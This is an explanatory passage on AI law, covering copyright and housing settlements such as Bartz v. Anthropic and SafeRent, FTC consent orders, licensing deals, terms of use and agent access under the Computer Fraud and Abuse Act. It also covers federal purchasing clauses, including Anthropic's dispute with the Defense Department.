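Justice Kennedy's majority opinion accepted disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act but limited them. Plaintiffs must identify a policy that causes a statistical disparity, not just show that the disparity exists. Defendants must be allowed to explain the valid interests their policies serve. Courts should order race-neutral remedies where possible and must avoid pushing defendants towards quotas. When the case returned to the trial court in Dallas, the group lost in 2016 because it had not tied the disparity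 to a specific policy.

Each limit is hard to apply to software. If a landlord's program, trained on past evictions, gives certain tenants lower scores, the tenants will argue that the policy was the decision to use the program, and the landlord will argue that the program only reflected differences in the tenants' records. The ruling leaves open whether accurately predicting past evictions is a valid interest if those evictions were biased, and whether a landlord who compares models by race is following the Court's advice or disregarding it.

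The 2015 case involved a state agency that made its own decisions, so the justices had no reason to consider vendors. Lower courts have begun to consider them in housing cases too, including in a suit against SafeRent, which scores prospective tenants. Of the five justices in the 2015 majority, only Sotomayor and Kagan are still on the Court, so tenants' lawyers may prefer to leave these questions with trial judges for now.

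## Settlements and consent orders

A lawsuit over AI can also end by agreement, without a court deciding who was right. Three kinds of agreement have shaped what AI companies do. They differ in whom they bind, who checks compliance, and how much outsiders can learn.

| | Private settlement | Class settlement | Consent order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it binds | The people and companies that sign | The defendant and every class member who does not opt out | The company named in the order |
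| Who supervises | Usually nobody; a party must sue over a breach | The judge who approved it | The agency or court that issued it |
| What becomes public | Often only that the parties settled | The agreement, the objections and the judge's reasons | The accusations and the order |
| AI example | Families and Character.AI | Authors and Anthropic | Federal Trade Commission and Rytr |

A judge has to review a class settlement because most of the people giving up their claims took no part in negotiating it.

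### What Anthropic agreed to

Under the *Class Action Settlement Agreement* (2025) in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Anthropic pays $1.5 billion in four instalments over two years. The later payments come due sooner if Anthropic raises at least $5 billion in a financing round or has a large stock-market listing. If Anthropic pays more than 30 days late, it owes interest at nine percentage points above the Treasury bill rate. It cannot recover unclaimed money.

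The settlement covers 482,460 books, at $3,109 each before fees. Authors and publishers qualify if Anthropic downloaded their book from either of two pirate libraries, LibGen and Pirate Library Mirror, and its copyright was registered in time. Anthropic downloaded more than seven million copies, so even allowing for duplicates, the settlement excludes most of the books.

Anthropic must also destroy the pirated files and any copies made from them, unless the law requires it to preserve them as evidence. It may keep the books it bought and scanned. Some copyright owners who opted out of the settlement are now suing, so Anthropic may have to keep certain files for years.

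In return, class members give up their claims over Anthropic's downloading, scanning and training up to 25 August 2025. They keep any claims over Claude's output and over anything Anthropic does later. The agreement is expressly not a licence, so the same authors could sue again if Anthropic downloaded the same books again.

The release covers only past claims, partly because of an earlier case. In 2011 a New York judge rejected a class settlement that would have released future claims over Google's book-scanning project. Judge Alsup compared the two deals in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Memorandum Opinion on Preliminary Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2025) and counted the "tailored release" in the newer one's favour. A developer that wants rights for the future has to negotiate with the owners.

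The $1.5 billion mainly settles the claim that Anthropic took and kept pirated copies of books, and is not a payment for AI training. Alsup had already ruled that training on books was fair use, and Anthropic stated in the agreement that no part of the two pirate libraries was in the training data of any model it had released commercially.

### Why a company that had won on training paid

Copyright owners can ask for statutory damages, which don't require proof of lost sales. The jury chooses an amount for each work within a range that depends on the infringer's state of mind.

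| Outcome at trial | Per work | For 482,460 works |
|---|---|---|
| Innocent infringement, minimum | $200 | $96 million |
| Ordinary infringement, minimum | $750 | $362 million |
| *The settlement* | *$3,109* | *$1.5 billion* |
| Ordinary infringement, maximum | $30,000 | $14.5 billion |
| Wilful infringement, maximum | $150,000 | $72.4 billion |

Alsup noted, citing an academic study, that $750 is also the most common award in copyright cases. If the jury had awarded that amount, Anthropic would have paid less than a quarter of what it agreed to pay.

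The unlikely outcomes explain the difference. Suppose Anthropic's lawyers saw a 25% chance of winning, a 60% chance of owing $750 a work, and a 15% chance that the jury would find wilful infringement and award an average of $20,000 a work. The $20,000 award is well below the maximum but would total $9.6 billion. The expected cost of a trial is then about $1.66 billion, of which $1.45 billion comes from the possible wilful finding. If the chance of a wilful finding were 10% and the chance of a $750 award 65%, the expected cost would be $1.2 billion, and a company that considered only expected cost would have refused the deal.

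Anthropic faced a single trial, so it could not count on an average outcome. A $9.6 billion judgment would have taken most of the $13 billion it raised from investors in September 2025. Defendants normally have to post security for a judgment while they appeal, so even a successful appeal could have come too late to help. Wolters Kluwer's *The Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement* traces the pressure to settle back to Alsup's decision to certify a class, which turned a suit by three authors into one over nearly half a million works, with trial set for December 2025.

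The authors also had reasons to settle. Anthropic had asked the Ninth Circuit to undo the class certification, and that request was fully briefed. If it had succeeded, most authors would have had to sue alone. The jury might have accepted that Anthropic reasonably believed its copying was fair use, and the judge could have cut a huge award.

In *Bargaining in the Shadow of the Law* (1979), an article about divorce, Mnookin and Kornhauser assume that each side in a settlement negotiation can estimate what a court would do. Neither side will accept much less than that, after allowing for cost and risk, so the law influences the terms of agreements that no judge dictates. They add that uncertainty and differences in how much risk each side can bear also affect the result.

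*Bartz* fits most of this. The authors were paid well for the piracy claims, on which Alsup had ruled for them, and received no separate payment for training, on which he had ruled against them. The first premise is the weak one, because a range from $96 million to $72.4 billion is too wide to be a useful estimate. The statute set those limits, and the settlement amount within them depended heavily on how much risk each side could tolerate.

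### Approval and objections

Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who took over the case from Alsup, approved the settlement on 20 July 2026. In her *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), she reported that owners had claimed 91.3% of the listed books. Only 350 valid opt-outs, covering 1,802 works, arrived on time, along with 54 objections or comments.

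Many objectors wanted more money, and the judge answered that they had not weighed the risk of losing the case. Veltman (2026), in *Authors have mixed feelings about the $1.5B Anthropic copyright infringement ruling*, reports that some authors think $3,100 a title is small compensation for the continuing threat they see from AI companies. Other objectors asked the judge to order Anthropic to delete its models, credit its sources or stop training on scanned books. She held that those requests went beyond the settlement.

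Owners of books that were not on the list, including several Italian publishers, asked to join. The judge overruled them because they could still bring their own claims. Those claims may be worth little, though, because an owner who did not register in time generally cannot get statutory damages, and the provable loss from one pirated copy may be little more than the price of a book.

The order also shows how firmly a class settlement binds people who want to leave. Donald Passman, an entertainment lawyer, tried to opt out on 30 June 2026, almost five months after the deadline. The judge refused because the administrator had mailed him three notices. She did excuse the Mexican novelist Laura Esquivel, who had learned of the deal a day late and then had a stroke.

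The judge was harder on the lawyers, who first asked for $300 million, later asked for $187.5 million, and received $101.6 million. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) reproduces a calculation that this leaves $3,127 for each claimed work. Where the publisher still holds the rights, the usual split gives the author half, or about $1,560. Bloomsbury has 14,087 titles on the list and stands to receive roughly $21 million, which many authors resent.

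Three appeals followed in August. Two came from law firms left out of the fee award, according to Law360's *Firms Cut From $101M Anthropic Atty Fees Appeal To 9th Circ*. The third came from a class member who objects to the payments, the fees and the exclusion of unregistered books. The administrator still expected to send the first payments, about 70% of each award, in the week of 23 November 2026, according to the Anthropic Copyright Settlement Website.

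### Did later deals copy the price?

The best-known AI copyright settlements soon after *Bartz* were in music. Universal Music settled with Udio, whose software generates songs, in October 2025, and Warner Music settled with Udio and its rival Suno the next month. The companies kept the sums confidential and combined them with licences for future products, which the *Bartz* settlement could not easily have done.

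The Next Web's *Judge signs off on Anthropic's $1.5bn book piracy settlement* notes that the deal sets no precedent. Its rate of $3,000 per book can still influence negotiations. If a developer pirated 100,000 registered books, the copyright owners can now ask for $300 million, four times the statutory minimum, and point out that a federal judge called that rate fair.

The developer can reply that Anthropic's position was unusually bad, because it faced a certified class, an imminent trial and a judge who had already rejected its defence of the pirate library. Another judge might follow *Kadrey* and treat the downloads as part of fair training. If the developer puts the chance of ending up in Anthropic's position at 40%, it would offer about $120 million. But about 100 authors and publishers who opted out of *Bartz* have sued Anthropic, hoping for more than $3,100 a book. Even if they owned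 all 1,802 excluded works, they could win at most about $270 million, so Anthropic can afford to fight them, but could not afford to fight the whole class.

### The families and Character.AI

In January 2026, court filings showed that Character.AI and Google had agreed to settle suits by families in Florida, Colorado, New York and Texas who said chatbots had harmed their children. In one of them, *Garcia*, a Florida judge had let a mother's product-liability claims go ahead. The parties did not disclose the terms, and Character.AI had already stopped minors from holding open-ended conversations with its chatbots in November 2025, so outsiders cannot tell whether the settlements changed the product.

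The law professor Owen Fiss gave the classic argument against settling cases in *Against Settlement* (1984). He wrote that when wealth is unequal, the poorer side may accept a bad offer because it needs money now or cannot pay for a trial. When the plaintiff is a group, nobody may have clear authority to consent for it. A judge who has not tried the case has little basis for supervising the agreement later. Above all, Fiss thought that courts exist to interpret public values and give them force, and that a settlement can bring peace without doing this.

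His last point applies best to the chatbot suits. An appeals court might have decided whether a chatbot's replies count as speech or as part of a product, which matters to every company that sells one. The settlements removed that chance in several states. It is impossible to judge whether the families accepted too little without knowing the settlement amounts.

*Bartz* is a harder test of Fiss's worry about consent. Three authors, two of them through their own companies, represented the whole class. No publisher served with them, which Alsup flagged as a possible problem. The deal included half a million works on the basis of mailed notices. The high claim rate suggests that most owners accepted the result, but they may not have liked it, since the alternative was to pay for their own lawsuit. The approval process partly addressed the worry about consent, since two judges read the terms,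 objectors got written answers, and the lawyers received much less than the fee they wanted.

Fiss also gives little weight to how hard a trial is on the people in it. A family that goes to trial over a child's death has to hear the company's lawyers argue that something else caused it. It seems unreasonable to ask parents to go through that to set a precedent for other people.

### Settlements that change how software is used

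Mary Louis, a Black woman in Massachusetts with years of references as a reliable tenant, applied for an apartment in 2021. SafeRent's software gave her a score of 324, and the landlord wanted at least 443. She planned to pay much of the rent with a housing voucher, a public subsidy that goes directly to the landlord. She and other applicants said the score disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants because it relied on credit history and ignored vouchers.

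In 2023, a federal judge refused to dismiss the plaintiffs' main housing claims against SafeRent. The company settled for about $2.3 million without admitting fault, and the court gave final approval in November 2024. For five years, SafeRent may not give landlords a score or a recommendation to accept or decline applicants who use vouchers unless an outside expert acceptable to the plaintiffs has validated the score.

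The settlement paid applicants in Massachusetts, but its limits on scoring apply nationally. Landlords who were not part of the suit lost a feature they had paid for, while competing screening companies can still score voucher holders. The settlement's rule about software is more specific than any a court has produced, and it applies to one company until 2029.

Massachusetts Attorney General Andrea Campbell accused Earnest, a student-loan company, of using AI models without testing them for unequal results. One input was the rate at which former students of the applicant's college defaulted on their loans, which she said worked against Black and Hispanic applicants. In July 2025 Earnest denied wrongdoing but agreed to pay $2.5 million, test its models and report to her office.

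The agreement is an assurance of discontinuance, a written promise filed with a state court. It falls between a private settlement and a consent order. Under the state's consumer-protection law, evidence that a company broke such a promise counts as initial proof of an illegal practice if the attorney general sues again.

Massachusetts's settlement with Earnest came less than three months after President Trump told federal agencies to give disparate impact low priority. Other lenders do not have to follow its terms, but they have a new reason to think that Massachusetts will act. In Parrillo's calculation, that raises the chance of a case. A lender might have a 70% chance of losing a case, with a $1 million defence bill and a $2.5 million penalty. If the chance of a case rose from 1% to 5%, the lender's expected cost of ignoring the issue would rise from $27,500 to $137,500, which is more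 than the cost of a $100,000 fair-lending test.

### The Federal Trade Commission's orders

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a ban on unfair and deceptive business practices, and it settles most of its AI cases. It usually publishes its accusations with a proposed order, takes public comments for 30 days, and votes on a final version that generally lasts 20 years. A company that breaks the order can owe more than $50,000 for each violation. Some settlements become federal court orders instead.

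| Company | Announced | Accusation | Main terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everalbum | January 2021 | Used customers' photos to develop face recognition without proper consent | Delete the photos and the models built from them |
| Rite Aid | December 2023 | Face recognition wrongly flagged shoppers as likely thieves | No face recognition for surveillance for five years |
| Rytr | September 2024 | Its writing tool produced detailed fake reviews | No service for generating reviews or testimonials |
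| DoNotPay | September 2024 | Sold a "robot lawyer" without testing it against a real one | Pay $193,000; no such claims without evidence |
| Workado | April 2025 | Advertised an AI detector as 98% accurate when a test found 53% | No accuracy claims without evidence |

Solove and Hartzog argued in *The FTC and the New Common Law of Privacy* (2014) that FTC consent orders work much like judge-made law. The FTC settles nearly every privacy case, so there are few court opinions, and lawyers study the complaints and orders instead to advise clients. The FTC stays broadly consistent with its earlier orders, so companies can predict what the agency will object to next.

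After requiring Everalbum to delete algorithms built from improperly obtained data, the FTC required the same of other companies, including Rite Aid. Developers can now expect this remedy, although the FTC developed it almost entirely through settlements. The *Bartz* agreement, by comparison, requires Anthropic to delete files but not its models.

The DoNotPay and Workado orders are weaker support for the idea that settlements set rules for AI, because they apply an old rule that advertisers need evidence for their claims. A lawyer could have advised a client to have that evidence without reading either order.

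Rytr is a harder test of the theory. According to the FTC, users could type a few words and get a review full of details they had not supplied, and some users produced thousands. Two of the five commissioners dissented, objecting that the tool had honest uses, such as helping a real customer write a draft, and that the FTC had not shown that anyone had posted a fake review. A court might have agreed, but none considered the objections because Rytr settled. The FTC set the order aside in December 2025, after its leadership had changed. A common-law court can also overrule itself, but it seldom does so within a year, and it usually has to wait for a new case.

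Congress also treated consent orders differently from orders issued after a contested case, a difference that Solove and Hartzog's comparison blurs. If the FTC wins a contested case and issues a final order, it can seek penalties from other companies that knowingly do the same thing, but the statute expressly excludes consent orders from that power. A rival of Rytr could therefore have copied the banned feature without owing a penalty under Rytr's order, although the FTC could have opened a new case against it.

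### Settling before the justices can rule

Parties can settle even after the Supreme Court has agreed to hear their case. This happened twice in cases about whether the Fair Housing Act allows disparate-impact claims.

In *Magner v. Gallagher*, landlords in St. Paul, Minnesota, said the city's strict enforcement of its housing code was reducing the supply of homes that Black tenants could afford. The Eighth Circuit let their claim continue, and the Supreme Court agreed to hear the city's appeal. In February 2012, less than three weeks before the argument, the city withdrew its appeal. It had reached an understanding with the US Justice Department, which wanted to protect disparate-impact law. The department declined to join two whistle-blower suits that accused St. Paul of misusing federal money. Republicans in Congress later called this an improper trade that cost taxpayers up to $200 million.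 Department officials defended it as a proper use of their discretion.

The justices then took *Mount Holly v. Mount Holly Gardens Citizens in Action*, about a New Jersey township's plan to demolish a mostly Black and Hispanic neighbourhood. The parties settled in November 2013, three weeks before the scheduled argument. Some residents got replacement homes and others got money to move.

Marc Galanter's *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* (1974) distinguishes repeat players, such as insurers and government agencies, which face the same question repeatedly, from litigants such as injured drivers, who may go to court only once. Repeat players can care more about the rule than about any one result. They settle the cases they expect to lose and appeal the ones they expect to win, so over time the precedents tend to favour them.

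The housing cases support this, though the "haves" were unusual. The repeat players were the Justice Department and the civil-rights groups that supported disparate-impact claims, and two local governments could gain most from an early ruling. Settlement protected two appeals court precedents, from the Eighth and Third Circuits, and gave the federal housing department time to issue a 2013 regulation recognising such claims.

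The *Magner* settlement did not keep the question of disparate-impact claims from the Court for long, because Texas was willing to litigate. The Court upheld those claims in *Inclusive Communities* in 2015, with the same nine justices who would have decided *Magner*. The doctrine's supporters may have been needlessly afraid, but the vote was five to four, and nobody can know whether Justice Kennedy would have voted the same way on St. Paul's facts.

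Anthropic is also a repeat player, and by settling it kept the Ninth Circuit from reviewing its loss over the pirate library. It also gave up the chance to turn its win on training into a precedent. Under Galanter's account, such a company would want to keep litigating the training issue, but Anthropic could not easily settle one half of the suit and appeal the other, and the piracy claim was too great a risk.

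Unlike a repeat player, Ross Intelligence is defunct, has no customers to reassure and will never train another model, which is one reason its case has got as far as a planned Supreme Court petition. If the justices took the case, Thomson Reuters, like the Mount Holly residents, would risk losing a favourable precedent. It could offer to forgive the damages, and Ross would have little reason to refuse. The justices would probably then dismiss the case and leave the Third Circuit's ruling in force, because they held in *U.S. Bancorp v. Bonner Mall* (1994) that a settlement does not normally justify vacating the decision below.

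## Contracts: licences, terms of use and government purchasing

Settlements mostly cover past conduct. The *Bartz* agreement released Anthropic from claims over books it had already copied but did not permit it to copy more. A company needs a contract to know what it may do in the future.

A contract between two parties can govern the conduct of thousands. A provider that sells a chatbot to a million businesses on identical terms in effect sets one rule for all of them, and few have the bargaining power to negotiate changes. A large customer can do something similar by requiring its suppliers to put the same terms in their own suppliers' contracts, which lawyers call flowing a clause down.

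Contracts are limited because they do not bind strangers. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), the Seventh Circuit contrasted copyright, which holds against everyone, with contracts, under which "strangers may do as they please". Suppose a newspaper licenses its archive to a developer that promises not to share it, and a careless employee passes the files to a rival. The newspaper can sue the developer for breaking its promise. It has no contract with the rival, so it would have to sue the rival under copyright or trade-secret law.

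### What publishers have sold

Most AI licences are confidential. The public terms come from company announcements, press reports and offers that authors leaked.

| Deal | What the buyer gets | Price |
|---|---|---|
| News Corp and OpenAI, May 2024 | Current and archived articles, to train models and answer questions | Reportedly more than $250 million over five years |
| Informa (owner of Taylor & Francis) and Microsoft, May 2024 | Academic content, with limits on word-for-word extracts | More than $10 million at first, then yearly payments to 2027 |
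| HarperCollins and an unnamed technology company, November 2024 | Selected non-fiction books for three years, if the author agrees | $5,000 a title, half to the author |
| New York Times and Amazon, May 2025 | Articles and recipes, to train models and show summaries and short excerpts | Reportedly $20 million to $25 million a year |
| Warner Music and Suno, November 2025 | Recordings for new, licensed models | Confidential |

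The HarperCollins terms are the most detailed. According to the Authors Guild, the developer's model could reproduce no more than 200 consecutive words or 5% of a book, and the developer promised not to scrape text from pirate sites. The promise about pirate sites also helps authors HarperCollins doesn't publish, although only HarperCollins can enforce it. The limit on copied text probably helps them too, because it is easier for a developer to apply one limit to a whole model than to apply it only to one publisher's books.

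HarperCollins charged $5,000 a title for a three-year licence, while Anthropic paid roughly $3,100 for each book it had pirated and got no licence. Under Judge Alsup's ruling, a developer could instead buy a printed copy for perhaps $30, scan it and train on it lawfully. Unless courts reject that approach, a publisher's licence has to offer something extra, such as clean files, new articles or the right to show excerpts.

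Warner's deal with Suno, which generates songs, also changed the product for users who had no part in the lawsuit or the contract. Suno agreed to retire its existing models once the licensed ones were ready, to stop free users from downloading songs, and to set a monthly download limit for paying customers.

### Does a licence prove market harm?

Publishers also cite these deals in court. They argue that because some developers pay for training data, a developer that takes it for free costs them a sale, which is market harm under the fourth fair-use factor.

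Developers answer, as Chhabria did in *Kadrey*, that counting lost licence fees as market harm is circular, because the owner was owed a fee only if the copying was not fair use. By that reasoning, a critic who quoted a novel without paying would harm the market for quotations, and no use would ever be fair.

The Second Circuit has been working on this problem for thirty years. In *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco* (1994), a Texaco scientist had photocopied journal articles for his files. The publishers already sold copying permits through a central clearing house, and the court counted the lost fees as harm to the publishers. It tried to avoid circular reasoning by counting only fees from "traditional, reasonable, or likely to be developed" markets, but a dissenting judge thought the reasoning was still circular.

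In *Bill Graham Archives v. Dorling Kindersley* (2006), the same court refused to count lost licence fees against a publisher that had printed small reproductions of Grateful Dead concert posters in a history of the band after failing to agree a price with the copyright owner. The court found the use transformative and held that an owner cannot prevent such uses by offering to sell licences for them.

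Under the two cases together, the missing licence fees count only if training is not transformative, which is decided under the first factor. If they do count, the *New York Times* can point to Amazon's payments. This matters most for the suits against OpenAI in New York, because any appeal from them goes to the Second Circuit. Elsewhere, Bibas counted a potential market for training data in *Ross*, while Alsup and Chhabria refused to. The Copyright Office's 2025 report is closer to Bibas's view, since it treats unlicensed use as harmful where a licensing market exists or is likely to develop.

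Chhabria is right about the logic, and the prices are also weak evidence of what the law requires because they can reflect developers' fear of losing in court. A developer that sees a 20% chance that a court will eventually make it pay $20,000 for a book would sensibly pay up to $4,000 for a licence now, even if training later turns out to be fair use.

The deals show, without circular reasoning, that a developer can get permission for books and newspapers at a known price. That weakens any claim that asking was impractical. It has little bearing on billions of web pages by people no developer could find.

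### When terms of use bind

A website's terms bind visitors who agreed to them. In the Ninth Circuit, a site must generally give conspicuous notice and get a clear sign of assent, such as a ticked box, and a link at the foot of the page is usually not enough. A scraper that never opens an account may therefore not have agreed to the terms. In January 2024 a federal judge in San Francisco rejected Meta's contract claim against Bright Data, a data-collection company, because Meta's terms did not forbid logged-out scraping of public pages. A scraper that plainly knows the terms and keeps coming back is more likely to be bound. The Second Circuit held such a company to a website's terms in *Register.com v. Verio* (2004).

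Copyright law can override even a valid agreement. Genius, a website that publishes song lyrics, suspected Google of copying its transcriptions into search results. It planted a pattern of straight and curly apostrophes that spelled "red handed" in Morse code, and the pattern appeared in Google's results. Genius did not own the lyrics, which belong to songwriters and music publishers, so it sued Google for breaking its terms of use, which forbade commercial copying.

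In *ML Genius v. Google* (2022), the Second Circuit held that the Copyright Act blocked Genius's contract claim. The Act overrides state-law rights equivalent to copyright, and the court treated a promise not to copy as equivalent. The Seventh Circuit had taken nearly the opposite view in *ProCD*, where it enforced a licence that stopped a customer from reselling telephone listings that copyright did not protect. Genius asked the Supreme Court to resolve the conflict, but the justices declined the case in June 2023 after the Solicitor General advised against taking it.

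The Second Circuit decided *Genius* in a summary order, which does not bind later panels, even in New York. Judge Alsup reached a similar result for different reasons in 2024, when he dismissed X's claims against Bright Data over scraped posts. X's users owned the posts, and he thought X was trying to run a private copyright system over their writing.

AI companies depend on the same kind of terms. OpenAI's customers may not use its output "to develop models that compete with OpenAI", and Anthropic has a similar ban. The companies may have no other protection for the text their models produce, since copyright requires a human author. Peter Henderson and Mark Lemley argued in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* that such bans are largely unenforceable, partly because copyright law may override them.

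That probably goes too far for a paying business customer. A promise not to build a rival product concerns what the customer does with the text, and is further from copyright than the promise not to copy in Genius's terms. The provider can also close the account without going to court. But someone who trains a model on chatbot answers that other people posted online has made no promise to the provider. AI companies face such contract claims too. Reddit sued Anthropic in June 2025, alleging that it broke the site's user agreement by scraping posts.

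### Whose agent is it?

Some sites rely on computer-access law to keep out automated visitors who never accepted their terms. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act forbids accessing a protected computer without authorisation. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) describes *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), in which the Ninth Circuit held that once Facebook had sent a company a letter telling it to stop, any further access was unauthorised, even though users had willingly shared their passwords with the company. The ruling in effect let a platform use federal law to enforce a ban based on its own terms.

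Amazon tried this against Perplexity, whose Comet browser includes an AI assistant that can shop for its user. A trial judge barred the assistant from Amazon's site while the case continued. On 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit lifted the ban. It held that when a customer gives the assistant a task, it is "the user who 'accessed' Amazon's computers", as quoted in Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). It therefore found Amazon unlikely to win under either the federal act or California's equivalent. The court left its ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

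EFF, which filed a brief in the case, calls this the right answer because users, not Perplexity, operate the tool. The argument is strongest for a task such as "reorder my coffee" and would be weaker for an agent that chose its own sites and worked for days without instructions.

The ruling moves the legal risk to the customer, as Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) points out in its headline. The customer also accepted Amazon's terms. Amazon can forbid shopping agents in those terms and close the accounts of customers who use such agents, but it has to be willing to lose the sales. That would be hard for a store that most people could do without.

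### Federal purchasing clauses

The US government spent about $755 billion on contracts in the 2024 fiscal year, so its standard clauses affect companies well beyond Washington. In July 2025, President Trump used this purchasing power by telling agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. The government can ask for this in products it buys, but the First Amendment would make it very hard for Congress to impose the same rule on every developer.

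The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs the catalogue of pre-approved suppliers that many agencies buy from, went further in March 2026. It proposed a clause for its contracts for AI capabilities, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), under which sellers would have granted an irrevocable licence to use their AI "for any lawful Government purpose". The clause would also have overridden conflicting commercial terms, including sellers' safety policies.

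Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause* gives the example of a 200-person company that sells a document-analysis tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs. The company would have to certify that the AI provider behind its tool complied with the whole clause. But it could not negotiate either the clause or the click-through agreement through which it gets the provider's model.

The Coalition for Government Procurement (2026), which represents contractors, asked GSA to exempt AI that a contractor uses only incidentally. GSA first postponed the clause, then published a narrower version limited to language models on 17 June. According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), the new draft drops the sweeping licence, caps what a seller can owe for removing its system, and gives the seller a chance to fix a breach before GSA cancels the contract. The clause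 was still a proposal in late July, according to *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026).

### Anthropic and the Defense Department

The Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, made the same demand of its suppliers and did not withdraw it. It had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024 and signed an agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025. Anthropic's usage policy for the department allowed work such as foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but forbade lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

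In the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, who also has the Workday case, called that ban "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic could not see how the department used Claude and had no technical means of stopping it.

In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every AI contract allow "any lawful use". He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave the company three days to accept. He said that if it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. Amodei refused on 26 February, arguing that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law was not written with AI surveillance in mind. He also offered to help the department move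 to another supplier.

The next day, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth forbade military contractors to do any business with the company. The department then formally excluded Anthropic under two procurement statutes. Anthropic had to challenge the exclusions in two courts, because Congress gave the D.C. Circuit sole power to review decisions under the newer statute.

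| | Judge Lin, San Francisco, 27 August 2026 | D.C. Circuit, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | A military procurement law, 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| What counts as a risk | An "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" may manipulate a product so that it fails |
| Why the government acted | To punish Anthropic for criticising it | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
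| Result | Designation and wider bans unlawful | Exclusion stands |

Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment, due process and the statute. She thought its fear of sabotage looked like a pretext. Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research and engineering, had described Anthropic as a hostile company, but two days later he emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. According to news reports in the court record, the National Security Agency, which is part of the department, had also begun using Anthropic's newer Mythos model.

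In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), two of three judges upheld the other exclusion. They accepted that Anthropic meant well, but held that the 2018 definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic had shown that it cannot alter or switch off a model once the department is running it. The majority replied that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the department cannot keep using old versions forever.

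Judge Henderson's dissent relied on the words around "manipulate" in the statute, which include "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function". She read them as a list of hostile and deceptive acts, which does not describe a supplier that states its limits openly. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, similarly criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to a different meaning.

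The majority had a real concern, since a commander needs to know that software will work in the middle of an operation. But every developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so on the majority's reading almost any AI supplier could count as a risk if it disagreed with the secretary about which requests to refuse. Henderson warned that Anthropic's replacement would also have to accept the secretary's terms or risk the same label.

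Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on 13 October, and the request was still pending in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse expects the court to agree because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

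For now, the department can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work on them. Lin's order protects Anthropic's sales to other agencies, and to defence contractors for work unrelated to the military. The company told her that losing the protection would cost it billions of dollars in 2026.

### Should the government make policy by purchase?

The best argument for making AI rules through government purchasing is that someone has to decide how the military uses AI, and voters can remove a president but not a supplier. Anthropic also made policy by contract when it banned mass surveillance, without a public vote. Purchasing is also quick, and the government can use it to test a rule before Congress imposes it on everyone. In the 1980s the government ordered about 5,000 Ford cars with airbags, years before the law required airbags.

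However, a purchasing clause can avoid the steps that make a regulation legitimate. GSA announced its March draft through a routine update of its supplier catalogue, with a short comment period and no formal rulemaking, according to Sheppard Mullin's *GSA’s New Proposed “American AI” Clause for Schedule Contracts* (2026). A new administration can rewrite the clause just as easily. A buyer this large can also use a contract to control what sellers do elsewhere. The Supreme Court limited this in *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2013), holding that the government may not use funding conditions to control a recipient's speech outside the programme it pays for.

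Lin sensibly accepted that the department could choose any AI supplier, but struck down the measures that went further and punished Anthropic. Hegseth's ban on contractors, for example, would have stopped a company that made boots for the army from using Claude to answer its customers' emails, which has nothing to do with whether Claude is safe in a weapons system.

None of this settles whether the government should use AI for mass surveillance. Amodei's argument that the law is out of date is better addressed to Congress, because a supplier's ban no longer limits a customer who switches to another supplier. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic.

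### Writers and actors

Collective agreements are an exception to the rule that a contract binds only the parties to it. Under US labour law, a union negotiates for everyone in its bargaining unit, so the contract covers workers who voted against it or never joined the union.

After a 148-day strike in 2023, the Writers Guild of America won AI terms in its agreement with the main Hollywood studios. Text from a chatbot does not count as literary material, so a studio cannot give a writer a chatbot's draft and pay only the lower fee for a rewrite, or use the draft to deny the writer a credit. Studios must disclose any AI-generated material they give writers, and they cannot require writers to use AI. The two sides could not agree on whether studios may train models on scripts, so the guild reserved its right to argue that they may not.

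The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, won rules on digital replicas the same year. A studio that scans an actor it has hired needs the actor's consent for each use of the replica in a production, and must pay for the days the actor would otherwise have worked. A studio that wants to use a wholly synthetic performer in place of a human one must tell the union and give it a chance to bargain.

The rules in the union agreements are more specific than any that a court or legislature had then made for the film industry, and the unions have the staff to enforce them. But a producer that never signed can cast a synthetic actor without telling anyone. The agreements were due to expire in May and June 2026, so the unions had to defend every clause in a new round of bargaining.

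### Who pays when something goes wrong

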